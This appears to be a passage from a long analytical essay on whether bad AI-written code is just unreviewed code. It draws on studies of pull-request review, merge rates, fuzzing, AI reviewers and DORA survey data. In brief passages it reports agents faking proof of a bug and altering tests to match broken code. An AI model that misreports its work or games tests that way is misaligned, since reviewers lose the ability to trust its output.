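A complaint about the tool can be fair even if a careless developer also contributed to every flaw. A defender can reply that developers choose their model too, and that a careful developer will fix the flaws from either one. That is good advice for a developer, but a company with 1,000 developers may find it easier to change the tool than everyone's habits, and the tool's maker can improve it for all of its users at once.

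### Whether a competent reviewer would catch the flaws

If "competent" means able to catch the flaws, the second premise is true by definition and predicts nothing. Testing it requires choosing reviewers by their qualifications and then seeing which flaws they miss.

The internet company Cloudflare provided something close to this in early 2025, when it released a library for OAuth, a standard that lets people give one program limited access to their account in another without sharing a password. Cloudflare said in the project's notes, which a user called gregorywegory quoted on Hacker News, that it had written the library largely with Claude and that its engineers had "thoroughly reviewed" the output, with careful attention to security. It added that the reviewers were security experts who had compared every line with the relevant standards.

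Two flaws became public on 1 May 2025. One let an attacker make the library skip PKCE, according to *CVE-2025-4144* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. PKCE checks that the program receiving access is the one that requested it. INCIBE rates the flaw medium, partly because PKCE is an extra layer of defense, while stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider* lists it as critical, with a score of 9.8 out of 10.

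The other flaw was that the library sent users back to the program they had come from without properly checking that the return address was one the program had registered. According to an advisory published by GitLab (2025), an attacker could have stolen the login credentials of someone who had used the service before by luring them to a malicious website. Like the shop's exposed invoices, both flaws came from a missing or incomplete check, so the library would have worked normally for honest users.

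Expert reviewers can therefore miss serious flaws in AI-written code. But they miss flaws in human code too, and the defender only needs reviewers to do about as well with AI code as with human code. The Cloudflare case can't test this because no similar team wrote the same library by hand. It's also unclear from the advisories whether Claude or an engineer wrote the faulty lines.

The main objection to the weaker premise is that AI errors look more plausible than human ones. When developers work on something beyond their ability, their code often has vague names or a confused structure, which gives reviewers a reason to slow down. A model can write tidy code with confident comments whether or not the logic is right.

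In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI. Of the 158 who described AI pull requests as harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 41% mentioned the AI's lack of knowledge of the project.

The same survey suggests that reviewers make up for this by being more careful. About 65% initially trusted AI pull requests less than human ones. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 44% said they would block it if AI had written it, compared with 19% if a person had. However, the survey records what reviewers say they do, and many of the people invited were active in established open-source projects and may be more careful than most.

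Experiments that label code by who or what wrote it have found less difference in what reviewers actually do. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code randomly labeled with the author's seniority and use of AI. The seniority label influenced their ratings, but the AI label didn't. Rahman and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a change. Labeling it as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. An eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), found that reviewers spent longer on code labeled as AI-written but didn't examine it more closely.

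None of these experiments tests whether AI errors are harder to spot, because the code is the same under both labels. In the eye-tracking study, people wrote all the code before October 2021, and the researchers added the faults. A better test would mix real AI errors with real human ones, remove the labels and count how many of each the reviewers find.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, studied new code that duplicates a project's existing code in different words, a flaw that seems especially easy to miss. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, so two differently worded tax calculations should get similar numbers. They then compared the new functions in each pull request with the project's existing ones and scored the pull request by its closest match, with 1 being a perfect match. Across 617 pull requests to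 crewAI, a project for building AI agents, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

Because only the closest match counts, a pull request with ten new functions tends to score higher than one with a single new function, even if the code is equally original. Both averages are also far from a perfect match. The result suggests that agents repeat existing code more than people do, at least in this project, but it doesn't show how much more.

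Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on review comments from 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work contained more anger and disgust. The researchers think reviewers may relax because AI code looks plausible, but this goes well beyond their evidence. Reviewers may see little point in getting angry with a machine, and the researchers didn't check whether reviewers had missed the repetition. If agents do tend to repeat existing code, a reviewer who knows this can search for an existing function before approving a new one, as Huang and colleagues recommend.

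Reviewers also have to judge the tests that come with a change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to speed up slow programs and found that the tests in most of the merged fixes also passed on the old code. Such a test can't show that the program is now faster, but it can show that the new version gives the right answers, so accepting it isn't necessarily a mistake.

### What the review costs

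Suppose the invoice feature takes two hours to write by hand and 20 minutes to review. With AI, it takes 15 minutes to request and an hour to review. The total falls from 140 minutes to 75, and the tool saves the team time as long as the review takes less than about two hours. But the author has saved 105 minutes while the reviewer has lost 40. If the reviewer is a volunteer and the author is a stranger, the reviewer may reasonably feel that the tool has made things worse.

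*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made in the same projects, apparently without it.

| | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Share of merged pull requests with no revisions | 54.9% | 58.5% |
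| Typical number of later commits, if revised | 2 | 2 |

Only the difference in the share merged is statistically significant. The same developers submitted both groups of pull requests, so Claude Code's lower merge rate can't be due to careless developers being more likely to use AI. But some of the human pull requests were up to ten months older. Projects merged 87.0% of the human pull requests from the same months as the AI ones, which leaves a gap of about three points that could easily be chance.

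Watanabe and colleagues attribute most rejections more to circumstances, such as someone else solving the problem first, than to bad code, but the reasons are hard to know because 59 of the 92 rejected AI pull requests were closed without explanation. Merge rates also vary between tools. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that projects merged 65% of 8,106 pull requests in which agents attempted fixes, with rates from 43% for Devin to 82% for OpenAI's Codex. The agents worked for different people on different projects, so these rates don't show which agent is more skilled.

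Of the 475 Claude Code pull requests that projects merged, 214 (45%) changed between submission and merging. The revisions included a bug fix in 102 of them, about one in five of all merged pull requests. One early version treated file-handling failures as warnings when the program should have stopped. Claude was a named co-author of revisions to 88 of the 214, so 45% is not the share that needed human revision, although in those cases a person may have spotted the problem and had Claude fix it.

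Measured by commits and changed lines, AI pull requests take little more work to finish than human ones, but the study didn't count the time people spent reading. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 21% of reviewers said they rewrite part of the AI's trickier logic to check it, nearly twice the share who do so for human code. Someone who often has to do that won't save much time.

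The Cloudflare engineer Kenton Varda found Claude's code worth the work of reviewing it, even for security software. He had expected to laugh at terrible code, but it "actually looked pretty good", according to the project notes quoted in duncan.dev's *Cloudflare's OAuth provider written by Claude*. Almost every feature still needed several rounds of refinement. Varda knew the subject well, and a developer who had to learn OAuth first would have needed much more time to do the same review.

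So the third premise is probably true for many everyday tasks, provided that the people who save the time also do the checking or employ those who do.

### Whether people choose to skip the review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. In projects that also had human pull requests in the data, however, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human ones, and people took part in the discussion of about 30% of each. The 61% figure alone therefore doesn't show that developers review AI code less often than human code.

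About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Some people may have read the code without commenting, but most changes in these projects got no visible human attention, whoever wrote them. This helps the defender because it suggests that skipping review is an old habit that AI didn't introduce. But it also means that the argument relies on a safeguard many projects never had.

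Some merges happen too quickly for much review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports a median merge time of 0.03 hours, just under two minutes, for agents' performance improvements, compared with 2.65 hours for humans'. The developer may have read the code before opening the pull request, but a second person would hardly have had time to read it.

Developers make these choices with tools that can encourage them not to read the code. A tool may let the user accept a suggestion with a single keystroke, or apply every change unless the user objects. Ptacek likes the code editor Zed because its agent mode "begs you to tab away and let it work". Ptacek means that users don't need to watch the agent make mistakes along the way, and still reads the finished code. Other users may not read it at all.

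An agent's description of its work can have a similar effect. The typical Claude Code pull request in Watanabe and colleagues' study had a 355-word description, compared with 56 words for a human one. A good description helps a reviewer, but because it is easier to read than the code, the reviewer may read it instead.

Better design might help. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the few students who approved an agent's changes file by file seemed to understand their programs better. A tool could require users to open each changed file before merging, or highlight the lines that control who can see what. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that agents attach a card listing their assumptions and the unusual cases they know about. If features like these would prevent flaws, it is fair to criticize a tool for lacking them.

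Defenders of the tools reply that nobody has to use the default settings. That is persuasive for an experienced developer working alone. An employee whose manager expects twice as much code may not have time to read it all, but then the complaint is against the manager, not the tool.

People who can't program are a harder case for the defender because they can't review the code themselves. They can keep the program private or pay somebody to check it, but to make that choice they have to know that a working program may still be unsafe. Even people who could program were overconfident about AI-assisted code in Perry and colleagues' experiment, so most beginners probably don't know this.

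### Four cases and a missing comparison

The argument makes a prediction that researchers could test. If missing review explains the bad code, it shouldn't matter who wrote the code once both kinds have had the same review. There are four cases to compare, and existing studies provide some evidence on each:

| Author | Reviewed | Not reviewed by a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The merged human solutions in METR's study | People working without AI in the experiments by Perry and colleagues and Jost and colleagues |
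| AI | Cloudflare's library | METR's AI-written changes; people working with AI in the same two experiments |

The two experiments compare AI-assisted and human code without a second reviewer. Only the older one, by Perry and colleagues, found signs that AI made security worse. Both experiments tested assistants, so they provide little evidence about agents.

METR's study compares reviewed human code with unreviewed AI code, so it can't separate the effect of who wrote the code from the effect of review. In the study by Liu and colleagues, nobody knows which AI commits a person had reviewed. The pull requests studied by Watanabe and colleagues have a similar problem, since a project can merge code without anyone reading it closely.

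The missing evidence is a count of the flaws that remain in human and AI code after the same review. A merge rate can't replace that count. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran static analysis on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that merging is not a reliable sign of quality. Merging may depend more on who submits the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests and found that facts about the submitter were the strongest predictors of merging, for agents' work as well as people's. That could mean that skilled people get good work out of agents, as the defender would expect, or that reviewers are easier on people they trust.

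Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, came closest to the missing comparison. They followed merged pull requests from the first half of 2025 and counted how many needed a bug fix within 30 days. A fix counted only if it changed one of the same files and a human or AI judge confirmed that it repaired the original change. By this measure, 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of people's needed a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

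That is about one extra fix for every 75 merged pull requests. This counts against the defender's prediction, but the researchers didn't control for review, and people may have given agents different work. The count also leaves out flaws that nobody fixed. Agents made about 70% of the fixes to their own code, and if agents make repairs easier, flaws in their code may be more likely to get fixed and therefore counted.

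It isn't clear whether more review would have helped. Overall, the agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within a single project, though, pull requests with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Reviewers probably have more to say about difficult changes, which are also more likely to go wrong.

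*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found no such gap at one company. It compared pull requests labeled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month. Developers opened a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-labeled pull request, but they also opened more pull requests for new features. Adjusting for how busy they were reduced the difference in bug fixes to 0.3 points.

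The two results don't really conflict. The company study counted any bug fix by the same author in the same project, even if it had nothing to do with the earlier change, so it could easily miss a small effect. Judging by its reported p-value, the true difference could be from about 1.8 points in AI's favor to 2.4 points against it. That range includes the 1.3-point gap Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found.

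A direct test would be to give the same requests to developers and agents, have the same people review all the results without knowing who wrote them, and then count the remaining flaws. If flaws were as rare as the fixes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, researchers would need about 2,500 changes from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. They would need far fewer if they had experts search every change for flaws instead of waiting for somebody to run into them.

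## How much review and testing can catch

The claim that bad AI code is just unreviewed code is true only if careful reading finds most flaws. The number of flaws reviewers find depends largely on how fast they read and how much they read at once.

In 2009, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk published a study of programmers on a training course who recorded every defect they found, whether by reading their code or later by compiling and testing it. The researchers could therefore estimate how many defects the programmers had missed while reading. Those who read 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in their code. At 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes five hours to read. The programmers were checking their own small programs, so the result is only a rough guide to what a colleague would find in a large one.

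Programmers often say that nobody can review more than about 400 lines of code at a time. That figure usually comes from a 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco by Smart Bear, a company that sold code review software. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line in longer changes, and Smart Bear advised staying below 400 lines, preferably below 200. But the study counted only the defects that reviewers reported, so it didn't show how many they missed. Longer changes may also contain more repetitive code, with fewer defects per line to find. The limit is a sensible rule of thumb, but the study didn't measure when reviewers lose concentration.

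Reviewers were 22% less likely to catch flaws in drafts that AI had polished, according to *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* (Sands, 2026), a report from the software company Atlassian. At that rate, a reviewer who would catch half of the flaws in a rough draft would catch 39% in a polished one. Atlassian describes the material as drafts, not code, so the figure may not apply to pull requests.

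### What else review is for

In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz argues that "code review is not for catching bugs". People overlook bugs they aren't looking for, stop noticing ones that keep recurring, and get tired. Lefkowitz would leave finding bugs to tests, security scanners and other automatic checks.

In this view, reviewers should instead notice when the same kind of mistake keeps getting through, so that someone can automate a check for it. Review also teaches newcomers how the team works and lets them question its habits. A reviewer who tells a new developer that the shop already has a tax calculation is mostly teaching.

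In a 2013 study at Microsoft by Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird, developers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but only about 14% of the review comments in a sample concerned defects. About twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked.

Glyph goes too far, since a check that finds half of the defects is worth having. The argument is more convincing as a warning against relying on review alone. A colleague who hears about the tax calculation will probably remember it next time, but Glyph doesn't think a language model that writes code can learn from a reviewer in this way. Teams can add the lesson to the agent's standing instructions, though Glyph expects this to work badly as the instructions pile up. The safer response is to add an automatic check that fails whenever the agent repeats the mistake.

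### Why review queues grow so quickly

Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because an experienced developer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than experienced developers can read it. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 pull requests merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged work would have taken an experienced developer without AI more than 24 hours, or three full working days. AI models made these estimates, so the exact times are uncertain.

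Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* has the largest set of figures on how AI use affects reviewers. It covers 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams over about two years to March 2026, using data collected by a platform that Faros sells. The report compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Between them, the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%.

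The fivefold figure comes from systems that track which stage a task has reached. It can include hours when the reviewer was busy with something else, so it doesn't mean reviewers spent five times as long reading. In the simplest model of a queue, where changes arrive at random, the average time a change takes to get through is one divided by the difference between the number of changes reviewers can handle in a day and the number that arrive. If the shop's reviewers can handle ten a day and five arrive, the average change takes 1 ÷ (10 − 5), or 0.2 days.

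Faros also found that pull requests became 51% larger on average and that developers merged 16% more of them. If larger changes take proportionally longer to read, the shop's reviewers can handle only 6.6 a day, while 5.8 arrive. The average time becomes 1 ÷ (6.6 − 5.8), or 1.25 days, about six times as long as before, even though reviewers read at the same speed and the number of pull requests grew only modestly. If the team kept arrivals at five a day, the average would be half as long.

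Faros also reports that 31.3% more pull requests merged without review by a person or an AI, but it doesn't give the starting level. If 10% merged unreviewed before, a 31.3% rise in that share would bring it to 13.1%. If the figure instead refers to the number of unreviewed merges, the share would be only 11.3%, because total merges also grew. Either would be a real decline in review, but a much smaller one than the claim that developers have stopped reading code implies.

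Other figures from Faros are harder to accept. It reports that monthly incidents rose by 58% and incidents per pull request by 243%. For both to be true of the same typical team, the number of pull requests would have to have fallen by more than half, yet developers merged more of them. The two averages probably come from different sets of teams, or a few teams with extreme changes dominate one of them.

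The results also vary greatly between Faros' datasets. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* lists a 91% rise in review time and a 154% rise in pull request size from Faros' 2025 study. In the new study, the rises were 441% and 51%. There was no comparison group, and Faros published only statistically significant correlations. It seems safe to conclude that queues grew as teams used more AI, but the size of the increase is unclear.

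### What developers and managers say

Atlassian asked more than 1,100 professionals and about 400 managers about AI for its 2026 survey. *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), an article on the Swiss news site Inside IT, reports that 87% of the professionals said AI helped them write and deliver code faster, and 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code. The share who said they saved at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in the previous survey to 25%.

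Inside IT also reports that 72% agreed their work had more friction than before AI. But InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that 28% noticed less friction. These add up to 100%, so the 72% probably includes people who noticed no change. InfoQ adds that managers reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. Some of the work that AI saves developers may therefore fall to their managers, though managers who see only the problems that reach them may overestimate the time it takes.

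Atlassian has an interest in this subject because it sells Rovo Dev, a tool for writing and reviewing code with AI, which it promotes in *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*. JetBrains also sells a product for the problem it describes, TeamCity, which builds and tests code automatically. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams in JetBrains's 2026 survey said the volume of AI changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess, but it doesn't give the number of teams that said so.

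Sonar, which sells code verification, claims in its *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* that AI writes 65% of committed code and that 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough. "Fast enough" could mean fast enough to be safe or fast enough to satisfy a manager.

### Who pays for the reading

Suppose a stranger has an agent write ten pull requests for an open-source project, spending five minutes on each, and a maintainer needs half an hour to judge each one. The stranger has spent 50 minutes and the maintainer five hours. Economists call a burden that people impose on others without compensating them an externality. A company at least has a reason to compare the time spent on writing and reviewing, because it pays for both, but the stranger has no such reason.

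Each accepted change takes more review work if the maintainer rejects most of the changes. AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human ones, says Lines in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, a podcast from LinearB, another company that sells engineering metrics. If so, reviewers must read more than twice as many AI-assisted pull requests as human ones for each one they accept. The gap in merge rates is far wider than the one Watanabe and colleagues found when they compared AI and human pull requests by the same developers, so much of it may come from who submits the code and what they are trying to do.

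Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code" when reviewing an agent's pull request. The reviewer then also has to do the author's job of working out what the change is for.

The maintainers of Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, responded by shifting some of the work back to contributors. In August 2025 they began requiring people to disclose AI use. In January 2026 they restricted AI-written pull requests to problems the project had already agreed to fix, and said they would close the rest. The following month Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released a system in which someone trusted must vouch for newcomers before they can contribute.

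Ghostty's maintainers use AI tools themselves, and in their policy they blame unqualified users rather than the tools, which is close to the defender's position. But the project needed new rules because the tools had made it so easy to send in bad code, and those rules also make contributing harder for careful newcomers, whom review is supposed to teach.

Osmani faces the same problem on popular open-source projects that get more pull requests in a day than one person could read carefully in an evening. He has Claude Code or Codex sort them by risk, spends a few minutes checking those that seem safe, and reads the dangerous ones closely. He also recommends refusing to review a change until its author states its purpose and supplies test results and proof that the code ran. This works best when a person has checked the proof, because an agent can fake it convincingly, as Dan Luu discovered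 with the video of a bug.

### Testing instead of reading

Luu defends shipping code that nobody has reviewed. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes Luu's time at Centaur, a small processor maker that had no code review by default. Centaur had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests all day. About 80% of the machines generated new random tests, and the rest reran old tests that had once found a bug. By Luu's account, fewer than one significant bug a year reached users.

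Random testing, or fuzzing, could find the shop's exposed invoices almost at once. A fuzzer could create 100 customers with a few orders each, have random customers request random invoices, and check that nobody receives another customer's invoice. About 99 of every 100 requests would be for somebody else's invoice, so the first request would probably reveal the missing check. The fuzzer could also compare the tax on the invoice with the tax at checkout to detect when the two copies of the tax rule no longer matched.

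Both tests depend on somebody thinking of the rule and on which inputs the fuzzer tries. Suppose an invoice is wrong only if the order includes a refund, a voucher and a foreign address. If each of these appears in 1% of the random orders, all three will appear together in one order in a million. If the fuzzer puts each into half of the orders, one in eight will have all three. But if it never creates a refund, it won't find the flaw however long it runs.

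Luu finds current models weak at testing. As of June 2026, a fuzzer written by an AI would usually find real bugs within minutes, often serious ones, but it missed basic cases that even a hasty human tester would cover. The models were also poor at combining the conditions that trigger a bug unless the user directed them in detail. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, describes the ordinary tests that models write as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review".

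Luu still thinks fuzzing works better than simply asking a model to look for bugs. In Luu's experience, fuzzing finds more bugs, usually sooner, and raises fewer false alarms. Other developers who tried it also found bugs quickly, including some in web browsers and in the official HTML specification. Luu had persuaded these developers to try it, and anyone who found nothing may not have written back.

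Testing took about 55% of the engineers' effort at Centaur, by Luu's estimate. Luu expects that an ordinary software company would still ship many more bugs if it put the same share of effort into its usual testing methods, because writing tests by hand is so inefficient. That may be right, but it rests on one person's experience of a few companies, as does Luu's guess that typical software companies ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person as Centaur.

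Luu hasn't yet gotten a set of agents to improve software without outside help. When agents make hundreds of changes a day, anything the tests don't protect gets worse quickly, so the tests need correcting. The corrections can come from a person, or from releasing a change to a few users and watching for complaints. At the shop, the second method would leave a few customers to discover that their invoices were public.

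Static analysis and formal specification can replace other parts of reading the code. Static analysis works well for flaws with a recognizable form, such as SQL injection, and a proof that the code meets its specification would rule out even a violation that affects one order in a million. Neither helps if nobody thinks of the rule about who may open an invoice.

### What AI reviewers find

AI agents reviewed 25% of the pull requests in Faros' data, up from none in its previous dataset. They can at least look at changes that nobody else would. Osmani reports that Anthropic's AI reviewer raised the share of the company's pull requests that got a substantive review from 16% to 54%, and that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong. But that error rate doesn't measure how many flaws the reviewer missed.

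*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 584 cases, each with a known defect. The best systems caught about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful, so a developer who judged it by its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it caught.

The one-third figure may be too high for defects in general, because an AI model had first removed cases it classified as undetectable by a reviewer. It may be too low for the best current agents, because most of the systems tested couldn't run the code, and an agent that can might find a crash it would miss by reading.

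In an earlier test of five models on 150 samples, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reported an F1 score of 0.847 on artificial examples and 0.066 on real pull requests. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws a reviewer finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. A reviewer would score 0.066 if half of its warnings were correct and it found about 3.5% of the flaws. However, scores on real code can be unfairly low because a correct warning counts as a false alarm if the flaw isn't on the researchers' list.

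The models' score also fell 15-fold from small changes to large ones. So AI reviewers, like people, seem to need small changes, and a team can't rely on them to review the huge pull requests that its developers don't want to read.

Catch rates are higher in vendors' own benchmarks. Osmani cites one, run by Greptile, in which Greptile's AI reviewer caught 82% of bugs and CodeRabbit caught 44%. Because reported catch rates range from 8% to 82%, a company would learn more by testing a reviewer on past bugs in its own code.

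Most of these tests also cover only one round of review. An author's fix can leave a flaw in place or create another, so *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,269 tasks that track defects through several rounds.

### Whether the author and the reviewer miss the same things

In the invented team from earlier, overloaded reviewers let 9.6 flaws through. An AI reviewer that caught a third of those would cut the number to 6.4. But if it caught only flaws that people would catch anyway, 9.6 would still ship. A second reviewer helps only if it catches flaws the first one misses, and the same applies to a reviewer built on the model that wrote the code.

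Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93.4% were not flagged by a second tool. Osmani takes this as a strong case for using reviewers that differ from one another. The low overlap is also a reason to worry about what all four missed. If two good reviewers work independently and each finds 30 flaws, with only three in common, each has found a tenth of what the other found. That suggests each has found about a tenth of all the flaws, so there would be about 300, most of them still undiscovered. Some of the flagged places weren't real flaws, though, and false alarms would also rarely overlap.

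*Bigger Isn't Always Better* found no benefit from combining several models. The models may have missed the same flaws, or each may have added about as many false alarms as real flaws.

The evidence that models share mistakes is better for other tasks. In a 2025 study of language models' test answers, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. People also share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

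Deng and colleagues' security experiment comes closest to testing how well a model reviews its own code. Telling the agent to review its changes made little difference to how often old flaws returned, but asking for production-ready code made them return much less often. The model therefore knew enough to avoid many of these flaws, but didn't find them when it reviewed its work without a particular danger in mind.

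That suggests asking the reviewer a specific question, such as whether one customer can open another's invoice, may matter more than switching models. Luu has had good results from giving agents different roles, including one that argues against the others, and found this more effective for the money than repeating the same question. Nobody seems to have measured how much a team gains when a different company's model reviews its code, though the experiment would be fairly simple.

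### Whether tested code counts as reviewed

Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer whom Osmani describes, ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading them. Chen writes detailed plans, 20 to 30 agents work from them, and an automated gate checks the code before it merges. Merging code mostly unread is vibe coding in the strict sense, though Chen has thought about the design more carefully than many people who skim a change and approve it.

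Centaur's engineers skipped review by a second person, but they had written the designs themselves, so at least one person understood each part. If an agent writes the code and nobody reads it, nobody has that understanding. Centaur's record is therefore good evidence that heavy testing can replace a reviewer, but weaker evidence that it can replace an author who knows the code.

Calling heavily tested code reviewed is misleading if nobody has read it, though it may still be safer than reviewed code. A million fuzzer requests that never returned another customer's invoice are more reassuring than a colleague's approval of the page after ten minutes. But fuzzing wouldn't show anyone that the shop already has a tax calculation, or lead them to question why it needs a second. Osmani also advises reading changes to the tests more closely than changes to the code, because an agent that breaks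 something may alter the test to match. For the invoice page, somebody should at least check that the rule about other people's invoices is still there.

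## Which developers and teams gain, and which lose

Centaur, the processor maker with 1,000 machines running tests all day, could probably have used agents heavily without many bad changes reaching its customers, but a shop with one developer and few tests could not. If that difference is typical, AI will help strong teams more than weak ones and widen the gap between them, as the amplifier thesis predicts. If AI instead helps the weakest teams most, the gap should narrow.

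An average can't show which of these is happening. Suppose three teams finish 10, 20 and 30 features a year by hand. AI could raise their average from 20 to 22 in at least three ways:

| Team | By hand | AI raises the floor | Everyone gains 10% | AI widens the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| Middling | 20 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Strong | 30 | 28 | 33 | 37 |
| Average | 20 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

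AI raises output by 10% in all three cases, but the difference between the strongest and weakest teams falls from 20 features to 12 in the first case and grows to 29 in the last, where the weakest team would have been better off without AI.

If every team produces 10% more, a gap of 20 features between two teams grows to 22, even though both gained in the same proportion. A literal amplifier works this way, multiplying everything by the same amount. People who call AI an amplifier usually mean that weak teams get worse, which is a stronger claim.

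### The survey behind the amplifier thesis

Harvey and DeBellis (2025) write in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* that "AI doesn't fix a team; it amplifies what's already there." This thesis is popular mostly because of DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that studies how teams deliver software.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) examined whether 15 features of a workplace affect how well AI works there. The researchers chose the features using expert opinion, their own earlier studies and interviews with 78 people who work in software development. They then surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 and looked for interactions, meaning cases where AI use was associated with better results when a feature was strong than when it was weak.

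Seven of the 15 features showed an interaction: a clear policy on AI, good internal data, AI tools that can read that data, good version control habits, working in small changes, a focus on users, and good internal platforms (shared tools that a company's developers use to build and run software).

DORA also compared heavier and lighter AI users with similar jobs and workplaces. The heavier users reported better code and higher throughput, which covers how often a team releases changes, how quickly a change reaches users and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. They also reported more instability, meaning more of their releases needed an urgent fix or were unplanned repairs.

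The differences were modest. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told the technology news site TechTarget that "it's not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement." A year earlier, DORA had estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% more instability. Only the throughput result later changed direction. DORA had changed its measures by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from better tools or more practice.

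DORA tested whether AI made instability less harmful and found no sign that it did. Unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout. This is evidence against the argument some people make that a team with AI can repair a bad release so quickly that it hardly matters.

### How much of the thesis the survey supports

DORA's evidence that weak teams get worse with AI is much weaker than its evidence that strong teams gain more. A clear loss appeared only on teams that lacked a focus on users, where people who used AI more reported that their team worked less effectively. For most of the other features, teams without the feature saw a benefit from AI that was smaller or too uncertain to detect.

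In the foreword's example from Adidas, teams that could work independently and got fast feedback reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%. Teams tied to the company's central business software gained little or nothing. In the table above, they would be like a weak team that stays at 10 features rather than dropping to 8.

Teams that worked in small changes reported larger gains from AI in product performance, but smaller gains in how effective each person felt. DORA thinks this is because people feel effective when AI produces a lot of code at once. Organizations with good internal platforms saw larger overall gains, but the people using AI there faced more friction.

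DORA doesn't list any of the seven features as reducing the instability that goes with AI, which is its most important result for software quality. Failed releases are the survey's closest measure of the quality of shipped software, so the survey provides no evidence that well-run teams escape the harm. Only one feature, AI tools that can read internal data, was associated with a larger gain in code quality.

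DORA says that it compares people and doesn't measure effects. It surveyed each respondent once, so it couldn't observe whether any team got better or worse after adopting AI.

Another problem is that the survey's measure of AI adoption combines how much people relied on AI, how often they turned to it when they had a problem, and how much they trusted the quality of its output. Someone who trusts AI's output will probably also think well of a program that AI helped write, so part of the link between adoption and code quality may come from the way DORA defined adoption.

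Cheerful people may also rate everything highly, including their AI tools, team and code. This would make heavy AI users report fewer failed releases, but they reported more. The finding on instability is therefore more believable than the one on code quality. It is also easier to remember whether last week's release failed than to judge the quality of a large program.

### What DORA and others have added since

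DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide for managers estimating their return on AI, repeats the thesis but offers no new test of it. It predicts that most organizations will follow a J-curve, in which performance dips after they adopt AI and later rises above its old level. Performance dips because people have to learn the tools, check AI's output (the "verification tax"), and adapt testing and approval to a larger volume of code. According to InfoQ (2026), DORA calls the guide's financial calculations a "high-uncertainty estimate".

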